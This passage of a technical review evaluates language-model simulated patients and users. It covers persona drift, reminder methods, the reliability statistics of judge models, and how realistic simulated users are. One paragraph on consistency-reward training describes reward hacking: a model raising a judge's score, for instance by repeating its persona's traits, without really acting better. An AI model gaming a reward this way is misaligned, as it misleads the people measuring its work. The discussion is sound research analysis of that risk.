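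Some students received a two-sentence reminder to follow their persona, and others received the whole description again. The researchers sent these messages either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In the last version, a monitor model identified which behaviours had faded and wrote an instruction about them. Each message stayed in the conversation only for the student's next reply.

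| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After a change in score | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After a change in score | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | After a change in score | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

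Without reminders, the simulated students lost almost three quarters of their observed ADHD behaviour. Sending reminders when a student's score changed had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The scores changed so often that these students received at least as many reminders as those on the fixed schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect on students with moderate traits.

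The effect of a fixed message wore off quickly. When the message repeated the whole persona, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a message and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't, although the second figure also includes the steep decline at the start. A developer using this method would probably need to repeat the persona before almost every reply.

The 87% figure covers only the decline after the second check, because no message could have an effect before then. By that point the students had already lost about 6 of the 7.7 points they would lose in total, so an earlier start might have helped more than a better message. The monitor also received the judges' ratings for each item on the scale, and the same judges then measured the result. The instructions may therefore have restored only the 18 behaviours on the list, rather than the student's character in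 general.

### Organising what the persona knows

A reminder repeats the character description, but the model still has to find the relevant part. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) organises the description to make this easier. Its prompt lists the character's core traits, then situations in which the character behaves in a particular way. Each situation comes with phrases meant to help the model recall it and limits on what the character knows at that time. Before replying, the model has to identify who the character is, pick the situation that fits the conversation and apply those limits.

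GPT-4.1 mini, calibrated with a human rater's scores, scored the replies from 1 to 10. The gains were small. Qwen3 8B rose from 7.95 with an ordinary description to 8.12 with Wang and colleagues' prompt. Llama 3.2 3B improved the most, from 7.11 to 7.61, while Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, went from 8.08 to 8.07. The researchers emphasise that a small model with their prompt matches large ones without it. This is true of the averages, but all of these scores are so close together that matching is not very hard. The structured description helped more than the instructions for using it when the two parts were tested separately on two small models.

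Our patient most needs to stay within what she is supposed to know, and on that ability Qwen3 8B improved only from 7.84 to 7.85. Each test also covers only a single reply, so the results can't show whether a better-organised persona stays in character longer. A developer who marks the items she has forgotten might still use the format to add situations in which she half remembers them.

### Rewarding consistency

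Abdulhai and colleagues use their scores to train the model that simulates a person, whereas reinforcement learning usually keeps that model fixed and trains the system that talks to it. Llama 3.1 8B plays a patient in therapy, a student or a chat partner. The judge compares each reply with the description, and consistent replies earn a reward. Proximal policy optimization, the training algorithm, then makes rewarded replies more likely, in small steps so that the model doesn't change too abruptly.

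Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and stayed high in longer conversations. Supervised fine-tuning did less well on all three roles. Both ADHD studies repeat the paper's headline claim that inconsistency fell by over 55%, which seems to be based only on the chat-partner result.

A simulated patient can be too consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified change, since real people calm down, change their minds and respond to the person they are talking to. Few doctors would find it realistic if an anxious patient were just as frightened after 15 minutes of calm explanation. PatientSim's confused patients are supposed to recover during the conversation.

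The model may also learn to raise the judge's score without acting better, which researchers call reward hacking. The prompt-to-line score is both the reward and the main measure of success, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the acting improved. The model playing our patient, for example, could easily earn the reward by saying in every reply that she is scared and can't remember. Human ratings of ten conversations with the trained models did support the improvement. According to the paper's tables, the judge also agreed with people about 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time (the text gives 77% and 69%). But agreement on ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee agreement on conversations from a model trained to score well with this judge.

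*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* cites a case in which training a simulator on a judge's score made it assign lower probability to what real people had said. The same check would work for a simulated patient. If training raises her consistency score but lowers the probability the model assigns to real patients' replies, it is making the simulation less realistic.

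## How far the judge's scores can be trusted

A judge model's score is useful only if people reading the same conversation would give roughly the same score. To check this, Kyung and colleagues had their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the 108 conversations between simulated patients and human doctors, then compared its scores with the doctors' own. Almost all of the doctors' scores were high, which makes agreement hard to measure.

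### Raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and AC2

The simplest measure is raw agreement, p_o, the share of conversations to which both raters give the same score. Two raters who never read the conversations would also agree sometimes, so other measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

agreement beyond chance = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula but estimate chance differently:

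kappa: p_e = Σₖ aₖbₖ

AC1: p_e = Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

Here aₖ is the share of conversations that the first rater scores k, bₖ is the same share for the second rater, πₖ is the average of the two, and K is the number of possible scores.

Suppose two raters give each of 100 dialogues either top marks or a lower mark.

| | Second rater: top marks | Second rater: lower |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: top marks | 90 | 5 |
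| First rater: lower | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater gives top marks to 95 of the 100 dialogues, so if they assigned those marks at random, their expected agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

The two measures differ so much because they correct differently for chance agreement between generous raters. Under kappa, two generous raters are expected to agree most of the time by chance, so these raters could beat chance only by giving low marks to the same dialogues, which they never did. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are rare when nearly all the marks are the same, so it subtracts very little for chance.

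A high AC1 shows that the two raters usually give the same mark, but that is not enough for comparing models, because the judge also has to recognise poor performances. Kappa shows that the raters never agreed that a performance was poor. But with so few low marks, a single agreement can change kappa considerably. If the raters had agreed on just one low mark (91, 4, 4 and 1 in the table), kappa would have been 0.16. In a sample like this, neither measure can show whether the judge recognises poor performances.

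AC2 extends AC1 to scales whose scores have an order, so that a 3 and a 4 count as partial agreement. Each pair of scores k and l has a weight wₖₗ between 0 and 1:

p_o = Σₖₗ wₖₗpₖₗ

p_e = T Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K(K − 1))

pₖₗ is the share of conversations that get k from one rater and l from the other, and T is the sum of all the weights. With quadratic weights, a common choice, wₖₗ = 1 − (k − l)² / (K − 1)². On a four-point scale, scores one point apart then count as 0.89 of an agreement, and scores two points apart as 0.56.

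### PatientSim's judge and its doctors

| Criterion | AC1 (95% interval) | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.897 (0.830 to 0.949) | 0.957 |
| Language | 0.347 (0.218 to 0.471) | 0.818 |
| Recall | 0.693 (0.585 to 0.786) | 0.916 |
| Confusion | 1.000 (1.000 to 1.000) | 1.000 |
| Realism | 0.321 (0.211 to 0.437) | 0.884 |

Kyung and colleagues argue that AC1 is too strict for a four-point scale because it treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. They conclude from the AC2 values that the judge aligns well with the doctors on all five criteria.

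That seems too generous for language and realism. With four possible scores, chance agreement in AC1 can't exceed 0.25, so each AC1 value implies a range for raw agreement. The judge and the doctor gave the same language score in somewhere from 35% to 51% of conversations, and the same realism score in somewhere from 32% to 49%.

AC2 can also be high simply because nobody gives low scores. Suppose the doctors gave every conversation a 4, and the judge randomly gave 60% of them a 3 and the rest a 4. AC2 with quadratic weights would be 0.89 and AC1 would be 0.30, very close to the published figures for realism, while kappa would be 0. The real scores may not look like this, but an AC2 of 0.884 isn't enough to rule it out.

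The judge seems to be stricter than the doctors on language and realism. The doctors' published averages imply a mean of about 3.92 over the five criteria they shared with the judge. In the separate conversations with the model doctor, the judge gave the same patient model 3.40 for language and 3.28 for realism. Uniform strictness would not change the ranking of models, but strictness that varies with the patient could, for instance if the judge marks down very short replies.

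Personality has the opposite problem, because agreement is high but nearly all the scores are high too. If the doctors gave 92 of 100 conversations a 4 and the rest a 3, a judge that gave every conversation a 4 without reading it would get an AC1 of 0.92, slightly higher than the real judge's 0.897.

The perfect agreement on confusion comes from only about eight conversations. Kyung and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping, recalculating the statistic on many random resamples of the data. When the raters agree on every case, every resample gives the same answer, so the interval has no width. But eight agreements out of eight are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 63%.

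The biggest gap in this validation is that it covers only Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the eight patient models. No doctor checked the judge's low scores for other models, such as Qwen2.5 72B with distrustful patients, though these scores are the main evidence that some models can't play difficult patients. The low scores may well be right, since a cheerful, cooperative "distrustful" patient is easy to spot, but the judge's published agreement with doctors comes almost entirely from good performances.

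The judge and the doctors may also have agreed partly because both knew which persona to look for, unlike the counsellors in the blind personality test.

No two doctors rated the same conversation for persona fidelity, so we can't compare the judge's agreement with doctors to doctors' agreement with each other. Doctors might give the same language score only half the time, in which case the judge is about as good as another doctor. This is quite possible, because the physicians in Dollis and colleagues' study disagreed widely about one patient's anxiety.

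Kyung and colleagues did make this comparison for another task. Three doctors rated each sentence for whether the details that the patient model had made up were medically plausible. AC1 was between 0.853 and 0.968 for pairs of doctors, and between 0.883 and 0.964 for Gemini paired with each doctor. Gemini agreed with the most critical doctor about as well as that doctor's colleagues did. Nearly all of these ratings were 4s, so the result has the same weakness as the one for personality, but it does show that Gemini agreed with the doctors no less than they agreed with each other.

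The judge also seems reliable on narrow factual questions. The researchers labelled 411 patient sentences by hand. When Gemini had found the right item in the medical record, it correctly decided whether the sentence agreed with that item 98% of the time. But many of the contradictions it flagged in Llama 3.3's conversations were debatable. For example, a patient might call a symptom "sudden" when the record says it began two weeks earlier.

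Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the eight models it judged. It gave itself the highest realism score, 3.37, ahead of Llama 3.3 at 3.28, but the second-lowest score for confusion, so it didn't favour itself on every measure. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose a better test, which they tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They measure how much higher a judge scores its own model family than another, then compare that gap with an unrelated judge's. None of their judges met their criterion for favouritism. PatientSim's results can't show whether Gemini favours itself, because no second judge scored the same conversations.

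### Can judge models tell characters apart?

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a more basic ability, identifying who is speaking. A model reads two turns of dialogue and the name of the first speaker, then divides its confidence among four or five candidates for the second speaker, each with a profile. Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels. Smaller sets come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert.

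The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right speaker 68.8% of the time. PatientSim's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 62.0%, and GPT-4o scored 40.9%. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8% on a sample of 50 items.

In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply tells Harry that he is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. A person would probably guess that Ron is the one replying. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron only 10%, largely because the reply sounded careful and logical. A judge that relies on tone in this way would also favour role-played patients who merely sound forgetful.

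The gap between models and people is hard to interpret, though. Zhou and colleagues started with over 110,000 items and removed those on which Qwen-max, another model, was more than 50% confident in the right answer, so the 68.8% is a score on deliberately hard cases. The volunteers answered items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider this choice conservative, but items that confuse a model are not necessarily hard for people.

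Some items are also faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, and DeepSeek-V3 split its confidence equally between them. In another, the answer key names Tywin Lannister, but the published explanation correctly supports his son Tyrion.

All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so 69% is not the limit for current models. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models in a related test, in which the judge scores several replies to the same message and only one suits the character. When the prompt suggested what to consider, GPT-5.4 gave the right reply the highest score in 73.0% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 72.8%. People did so in 87.0% of a sample of cases. The newer models are much better judges than most of the older ones, but they still make mistakes that people don't.

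Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that can't tell who is speaking can't assess how well they play a character. This doesn't hold for PatientSim, where the judge receives the persona and only two people are talking. A model that confuses Ron with Hermione could still detect that a patient who happily answers every question isn't distrustful. Identifying Ron may also depend on remembering the plot, which judging a medical consultation doesn't require.

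A weaker version of the argument does hold, because a judge that can't distinguish the assigned persona from similar ones will give high scores to any vivid performance. It might give an irritable patient a 4 for distrust just because she is rude. A developer can test for this without a human rater in two ways. One is to give the judge the wrong persona and check that the score falls, as Dollis and colleagues did. The other is to show the judge a conversation alongside all six of PatientSim's personality descriptions and ask which one the patient was playing.

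### Audits of judge models

Researchers have also audited judges on general tasks, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The largest such audit in this report, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The results for PatientSim's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, are fairly typical.

| Benchmark | Basis for the correct verdict | Raw agreement | Kappa |
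|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Experts' preferences | 82.5% | 0.437 |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 80.4% | 0.578 |
| RewardBench | Which answer was chosen over the other | 91.9% | 0.817 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was higher than kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across the 21 judges. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. The formula for kappa implies that

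p_o − kappa = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

They estimate chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. With raw agreement of 82.5%, the gap between raw agreement and kappa should then be about 9 points, but Gemini's was 39. Most of the difference probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa apparently includes. Reporting a chance-corrected figure is still good advice, but it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from the agreement reported in another study. As the worked case shows, the gap can also be far larger when nearly all the scores are the same.

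The audit also shows that a stable judge can still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its verdict when given the same pair again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.988. Yet it chose one of the two positions about 62.5% of the time, although each answer appeared in both. PatientSim's judge scores one conversation at a time, so it can't have this bias. Kyung and colleagues set its temperature to 0 to make the scores stable, but that doesn't show that the scores are correct.

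A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Prometheus did, and so did Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. It compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive versions of MiniMax's M2 against four sets of human judgments. Of 18 comparisons between one model and the next, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, both between the two smallest Qwen models. On one dataset, accuracy was 59.5% with the smallest Qwen and 53.0% with the largest, though the two intervals overlap.

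Better judges were less biased, but still had some bias. The smallest Qwen changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases when the two answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models did so in 11.7% to 14.7%. A developer who replaces an old judge for persona scoring therefore can't assume that the new scores are better than the old ones, or even comparable with them. The safest course is to score the old conversations again with the new judge.

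Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the smallest Qwen was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues estimate that the errors of repeated Qwen votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so each extra vote mostly repeated the same mistake. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

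These audits cover preferences and correctness rather than personality. The closest evidence on behavioural traits comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, where 151 people and three judge models rated how 25 models behave. The correlation between the people's and the judges' ratings was 0.63 for guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) but only 0.25 for deference (staying within the request and withholding opinions). For the other three traits, it was between 0.53 and 0.59. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with no relationship.

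Part of the disagreement between the judge and the human raters comes from inconsistency in the human ratings. When the researchers split those ratings in half at random, the two halves agreed much better on guardedness (a reliability of 0.62) than on deference (0.31). The deference ratings are mostly noise, so no judge could match them closely.

The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently also responded to other things, such as unnecessary preambles. A judge that bases its ratings mostly on length would give PatientSim's verbose patients high scores even if they never wandered off the subject.

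### Scoring several aspects separately

Better methods may answer some of these objections. Li and colleagues argue that judges overrate fluent, helpful replies because a single overall grade lets them ignore how the character would behave. Their method, PRISM, asks about three aspects of a reply:

- task framing, or what the speaker is trying to do
- interpersonal stance, or how the speaker relates to the other person
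- linguistic style, or how the speaker words things

For each aspect, the judge chooses between three descriptions written for the persona. For the stance of a highly agreeable person, they are roughly "warm and accommodating" (A), "mixed or hard to tell" (B) and "blunt or hard-edged" (C). PRISM takes the scores that the judge model assigns internally to the three answers, rather than its choice, and converts them into probabilities with the same exponential formula that RubriX uses. The reply's score is the average probability of A over the three aspects. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 for framing, 0.3 for stance and 0.6 for style, the reply scores 0.6, and the developer can see that stance is the problem.

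Li and colleagues use two main metrics, both of which compare a response that fits the persona with alternatives that don't. Pair-AUC is the share of these comparisons in which the fitting response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Strict group accuracy is the share of cases in which the fitting response scores higher than every alternative, with a tie counting as a failure. If a judge gives the fitting response a 4 and three alternatives a 4, a 3 and a 2, Pair-AUC is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83, but strict group accuracy is 0.

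The table shows both metrics as percentages on two tests. Social-Persona uses descriptions of characters such as Pinocchio. Big5-Hard uses Big Five traits, and its wrong answers are close to the right one, such as an extraverted reply where the persona calls for an agreeable one. A single grade is an overall score from 1 to 5.

| Judge and method | Pair-AUC, Social-Persona | Group accuracy, Social-Persona | Pair-AUC, Big5-Hard | Group accuracy, Big5-Hard |
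|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, single grade | 84.3 | 49.3 | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 91.1 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1, single grade | 73.3 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 89.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral, single grade | 81.2 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| Mistral, PRISM | 86.8 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.4, single grade | 92.5 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| People (50 groups per test) | 96.9 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 75.0 |

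PRISM improved every open model on both metrics. With PRISM, Qwen2.5 has a slightly higher Pair-AUC on the harder test than GPT-5.4, a much newer model.

The gains in group accuracy look larger than they are, because grades on a five-point scale often tie, while PRISM's probabilities almost never do. On an easier test with two options per group, Qwen's single grades tied about 16% of the time, as calculated from the difference between group accuracy and Pair-AUC. PRISM raised group accuracy on that test by 20 points but Pair-AUC by only 12. Pair-AUC is the fairer measure of how much better the judge recognizes what fits the persona.

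Scoring aspects separately may not be the main reason for PRISM's improvement. On Social-Persona, linguistic style alone gave Mistral a Pair-AUC of about 92, compared with 86.8 from averaging all three aspects, and Llama also did slightly better with style alone. Mistral reached 86.5 with a single grade when the prompt told it to consider the same three aspects first. Much of the benefit could come from using probabilities instead of whole numbers. To test this, Li and colleagues would need to compare PRISM with probability-based scores for one overall question.

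PRISM would need some changes to solve PatientSim's problems. It needs the model's internal scores, so it best suits open models. It also rates single replies, and none of its three aspects covers whether a patient remembers too much. A developer could add an aspect for memory and give the judge the medical record. Vocabulary counts could supplement the judge's assessment of language.

### Checks to report

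Norman et al. and Yang et al. each propose a checklist for studies that use judge models. Several checks, such as swapping the order of two answers, apply only when a judge compares outputs. The table adapts the rest to scoring simulated patients and adds the checks that PatientSim's results show are needed.

| What to report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| How often each human score occurred with each judge score | Whether agreement comes only from top marks; readers can also calculate kappa, AC1 or AC2 themselves |
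| Human ratings of good and bad performances, from several patient models | Whether the judge's low scores are right |
| Agreement between people who rated the same conversations | How well any judge could be expected to do |
| Scores with the wrong persona in the judge's prompt | Whether the judge rewards the assigned trait or any vivid acting |
| Scores from a second judge by another developer | Whether the ranking depends on the judge or favours its own family |
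| Repeated runs, with the number of missing or unreadable scores | How much of a small difference is noise or a software error |

Missing scores can distort measured accuracy. When Yang and colleagues had judges debate each other, accuracy appeared to rise by up to 32 points. But their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened, so they can't tell how much of the gain is real.

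DeShong and colleagues suggest running the easy checks first, so that experts review only promising judges. In their own trial, these checks caught coaching replies that had been cut off and a judge that reported false statements no other judge found. They stress that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Experts should therefore grade without seeing the judge's scores, and a judge passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out this last step.

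The most useful check missing from PatientSim would be to have two doctors rate all 34 of Qwen2.5 72B's distrustful and impatient patients, which would also show how far the doctors agree. The doctors who rated plausibility took about six minutes per conversation. At that speed, each doctor would need about three and a half hours.

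## Whether personas that fit their description resemble real people

If a new model played all of PatientSim's distrustful patients and the judge and two doctors gave each one a 4, the patients would match their description, but real distrustful patients might still behave quite differently. The judge compares the conversation with a written description, so if that description is a caricature, the model that plays the caricature most closely gets the highest score. PatientSim's distrustful patient openly challenges the doctor, but some distrustful people probably say very little and don't come back, and a model that played one of them could lose points.

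*MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for testing psychiatric AI, scores realism separately from fidelity, which it defines as consistency with the medical record. When the researchers removed the component that gives each simulated patient an individual way of presenting symptoms, the patients could often repeat facts from the record but sounded like case summaries.

### A vaguer PatientSim

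The doctors who talked to PatientSim's simulated patients rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average, but none of the rating criteria specifically covered whether the patients gave too much detail. *Think Like a Doctor* set out to correct that problem in simulated patients, since real ones may say only "my belly feels weird".

The revised prompt tells patients to be less specific and also changes some existing traits, based on interviews with physicians. Good recall now applies only to past medical history, so a patient can remember the date of an operation and still be unable to describe her pain. Patients with advanced English may offer their own diagnosis instead of describing symptoms.

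Three physicians compared the two versions in 41 dialogues. Each time, they saw a conversation with the original patient and two possible final replies, one from each version, unlabelled and in random order. The physicians preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and found the two comparable in 29.3%.

The three physicians hardly agreed with each other (AC1 0.06). Given how often they chose each option, this implies that two physicians made the same choice in about 36% of cases, which is what chance would produce. The researchers point out that two of the three agreed in 70% of cases, but at least two would match in almost 80% of cases if all three chose at random between three options. Agreement was higher (AC1 0.48) when the physicians made definite judgments in areas where they felt confident.

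The average preference for vagueness may still be real, since physicians with no preference would have picked each version about equally often. But the physicians compared two simulators with each other, not with real patients. Two physicians who read ten whole dialogues found the vagueness plausible, but noticed that the simulated patients mentioned some symptoms abruptly, late in the conversation. Some simulated patients also volunteered explanations such as "it seems related to my previous clot problem", possibly because of the new instruction about self-diagnosis.

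### Passing for real

Individual replies from simulated patients can be convincing. In the audit of *GPAgentBench-2K*, two physicians judged 93.8% of the simulated replies to be plausible for a real patient. Asking people to tell simulated conversations from real ones is a harder test.

*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot, and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The researchers then built a simulator that sets clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen human graders distinguished its conversations from real ones with 55% accuracy.

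If half the conversations are real, guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 55% is what graders would get if they recognised one conversation in ten and guessed the rest:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

If graders are right in 55% of 100 independent judgments, they could easily be guessing, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 judgments, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so graders who are right 55% of the time would have a small but real ability to tell the difference.

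Either way, this is a good result for the simulator and much stronger evidence than a judge model's realism score. But it covers conversations one at a time, so it doesn't show whether a whole set of simulated conversations is as varied as the real set.

### Simulated and real chatbot users

Liu and colleagues collected about 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots in 16 domains, including general health, mental health and job applications. For each conversation, a model summarised what the person wanted, and simulated users then pursued the same goal with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations as whole sets, on eight dimensions.

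| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants from each message, such as information or a draft |
| Feedback | Praise, complaints, requests to try again |
| Emotion | Joy, sadness, anger and so on |
| Identity | Personal details, relationships, past events, plans and beliefs |
| Knowledge | What the user seems to know and not know |
| Length | Number of words and turns |
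| Linguistics | Readability and range of vocabulary |
| Error | Grammatical and other mistakes |

For dimensions with categories, the difference between real users (p) and simulated ones (q) is the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of category k. The table gives d multiplied by 100, and 0 means the distributions are identical. The seven simulators are UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, and three ordinary models, each with two kinds of persona. The generic persona is "a human user". The informed persona fits the task, for example "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes".

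| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance, feedback | Distance, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, informed | 524 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
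| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted models wrote two to fourteen times as much as real people, gave more praise and revealed more about themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that these simulated users are easier to talk to than real ones, which could make a chatbot look better than it is. They also say that simulated users make fewer mistakes, but this isn't true of GPT-5.2 with a generic persona.

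With all three models, the informed persona made simulated users less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. A model told that it has diabetes tends to mention it, while a real person with diabetes may just ask for a recipe. A judge that sees the persona might well reward the mention, so a less realistic user could get a higher fidelity score.

Some of the difference in feedback may instead come from differences between the chatbots. The real users were probably talking mostly to older ones, and may have had more to complain about.

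UserLM came closest to real people on most measures, but it had advantages. Some of the test conversations came from a collection used to train it, and the researchers made it retry any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. It did much worse in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which compared 31 simulators with 451 people in customer-service tasks. UserLM scored 62.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Training on real users seems to help mostly in situations like those in the training data.

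The people in that study were paid to take part and given written instructions about what to ask for, so they were also playing a role. Real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

Simulated users may also resemble some groups less than others. *Lost in Simulation*, a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

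### The average patient

Simulated patients with the same condition can also be too similar to each other. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested this with 17 models and standard questionnaires. One is the PHQ-9, which rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The study compares simulated and real respondents with the same total score, so that differences in severity don't affect the result. Its measure of variety is the expected difference between two respondents X and X′ with the same total t:

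D(t) = E[Σₖ |Xₖ − X′ₖ|]

For example, a patient who answers 2 to all nine questions has a total of 18, and so does one who answers 3 to six questions and 0 to the other three. Summed question by question, the difference between their answers is 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12, while two patients who both answer 2 throughout have a difference of 0.

Across the questionnaires, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated ones. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, while the models did so at most 4.5% of the time. The models apparently give each symptom the level typical of the stated severity, so nearly every simulated patient has nearly every symptom. Models told they were mildly depressed had a median total of 12, which is in the questionnaire's moderate range.

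To test whether anyone imitating a patient would answer "not at all" less often than real patients, the study includes students who were told to fake the psychological after-effects of an injury for money. They gave that answer 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. For the models, the ratio was at most 0.37. The comparison rests on one small study with 39 fakers, but the gap is large.

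A persona that names only one of four severities carries at most two bits of information, so most of the variety has to come from randomness in the models' answers, which are not very random. Among longer personas, biographies made little difference, and 400 different client descriptions produced only 43% to 68% distinct answer patterns, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. Giving the model a real person's symptoms to put into words worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the variety in interviews.

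PatientSim takes its symptoms from real records, so its patients probably have less of this problem. But it gives every overanxious patient the same personality description, and nobody has checked whether those patients differ from one another as much as real anxious people do.

### How people change their minds

Which information a model gets about a person matters more than how much it gets. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant's second rating from the same comments, the first rating, and the participant's familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

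Pohl and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the persona left out. The table shows the average difference between people's answers and the model's.

| Persona | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| Without demographics | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| Without personality | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Without either | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

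Leaving out this information had no consistent effect on the average difference, but this measure is weak because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With the complete persona, GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference of the six models but was off by 0.82 points for a typical participant, the second-largest such error. A persona could therefore improve predictions for individuals without changing the average differences in the table.

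A better reason to accept the result is that demographics and personality barely predicted how the real participants changed their minds, while their first answer mattered far more. When the models had to guess that answer from the rest of the persona, all six failed to reproduce people's views, both before and after the comments.

Even when given people's real first answers, the models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and mostly gave too few extreme answers. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with people's. Pohl and colleagues found no general trend when they compared OLMo 3 models at different stages of training, although assistant training is an obvious possible cause. The harm that Jun and colleagues found for immoral characters may not extend to ordinary opinions.

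For our patient, the equivalent of the first answer might be what she already believes about her chest pain. If her father died of a heart attack and she thinks she is having one, that could affect what she says more than the word "overanxious" does.

### The Oxford trial

Testing with unrealistic simulated users can miss a serious failure. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

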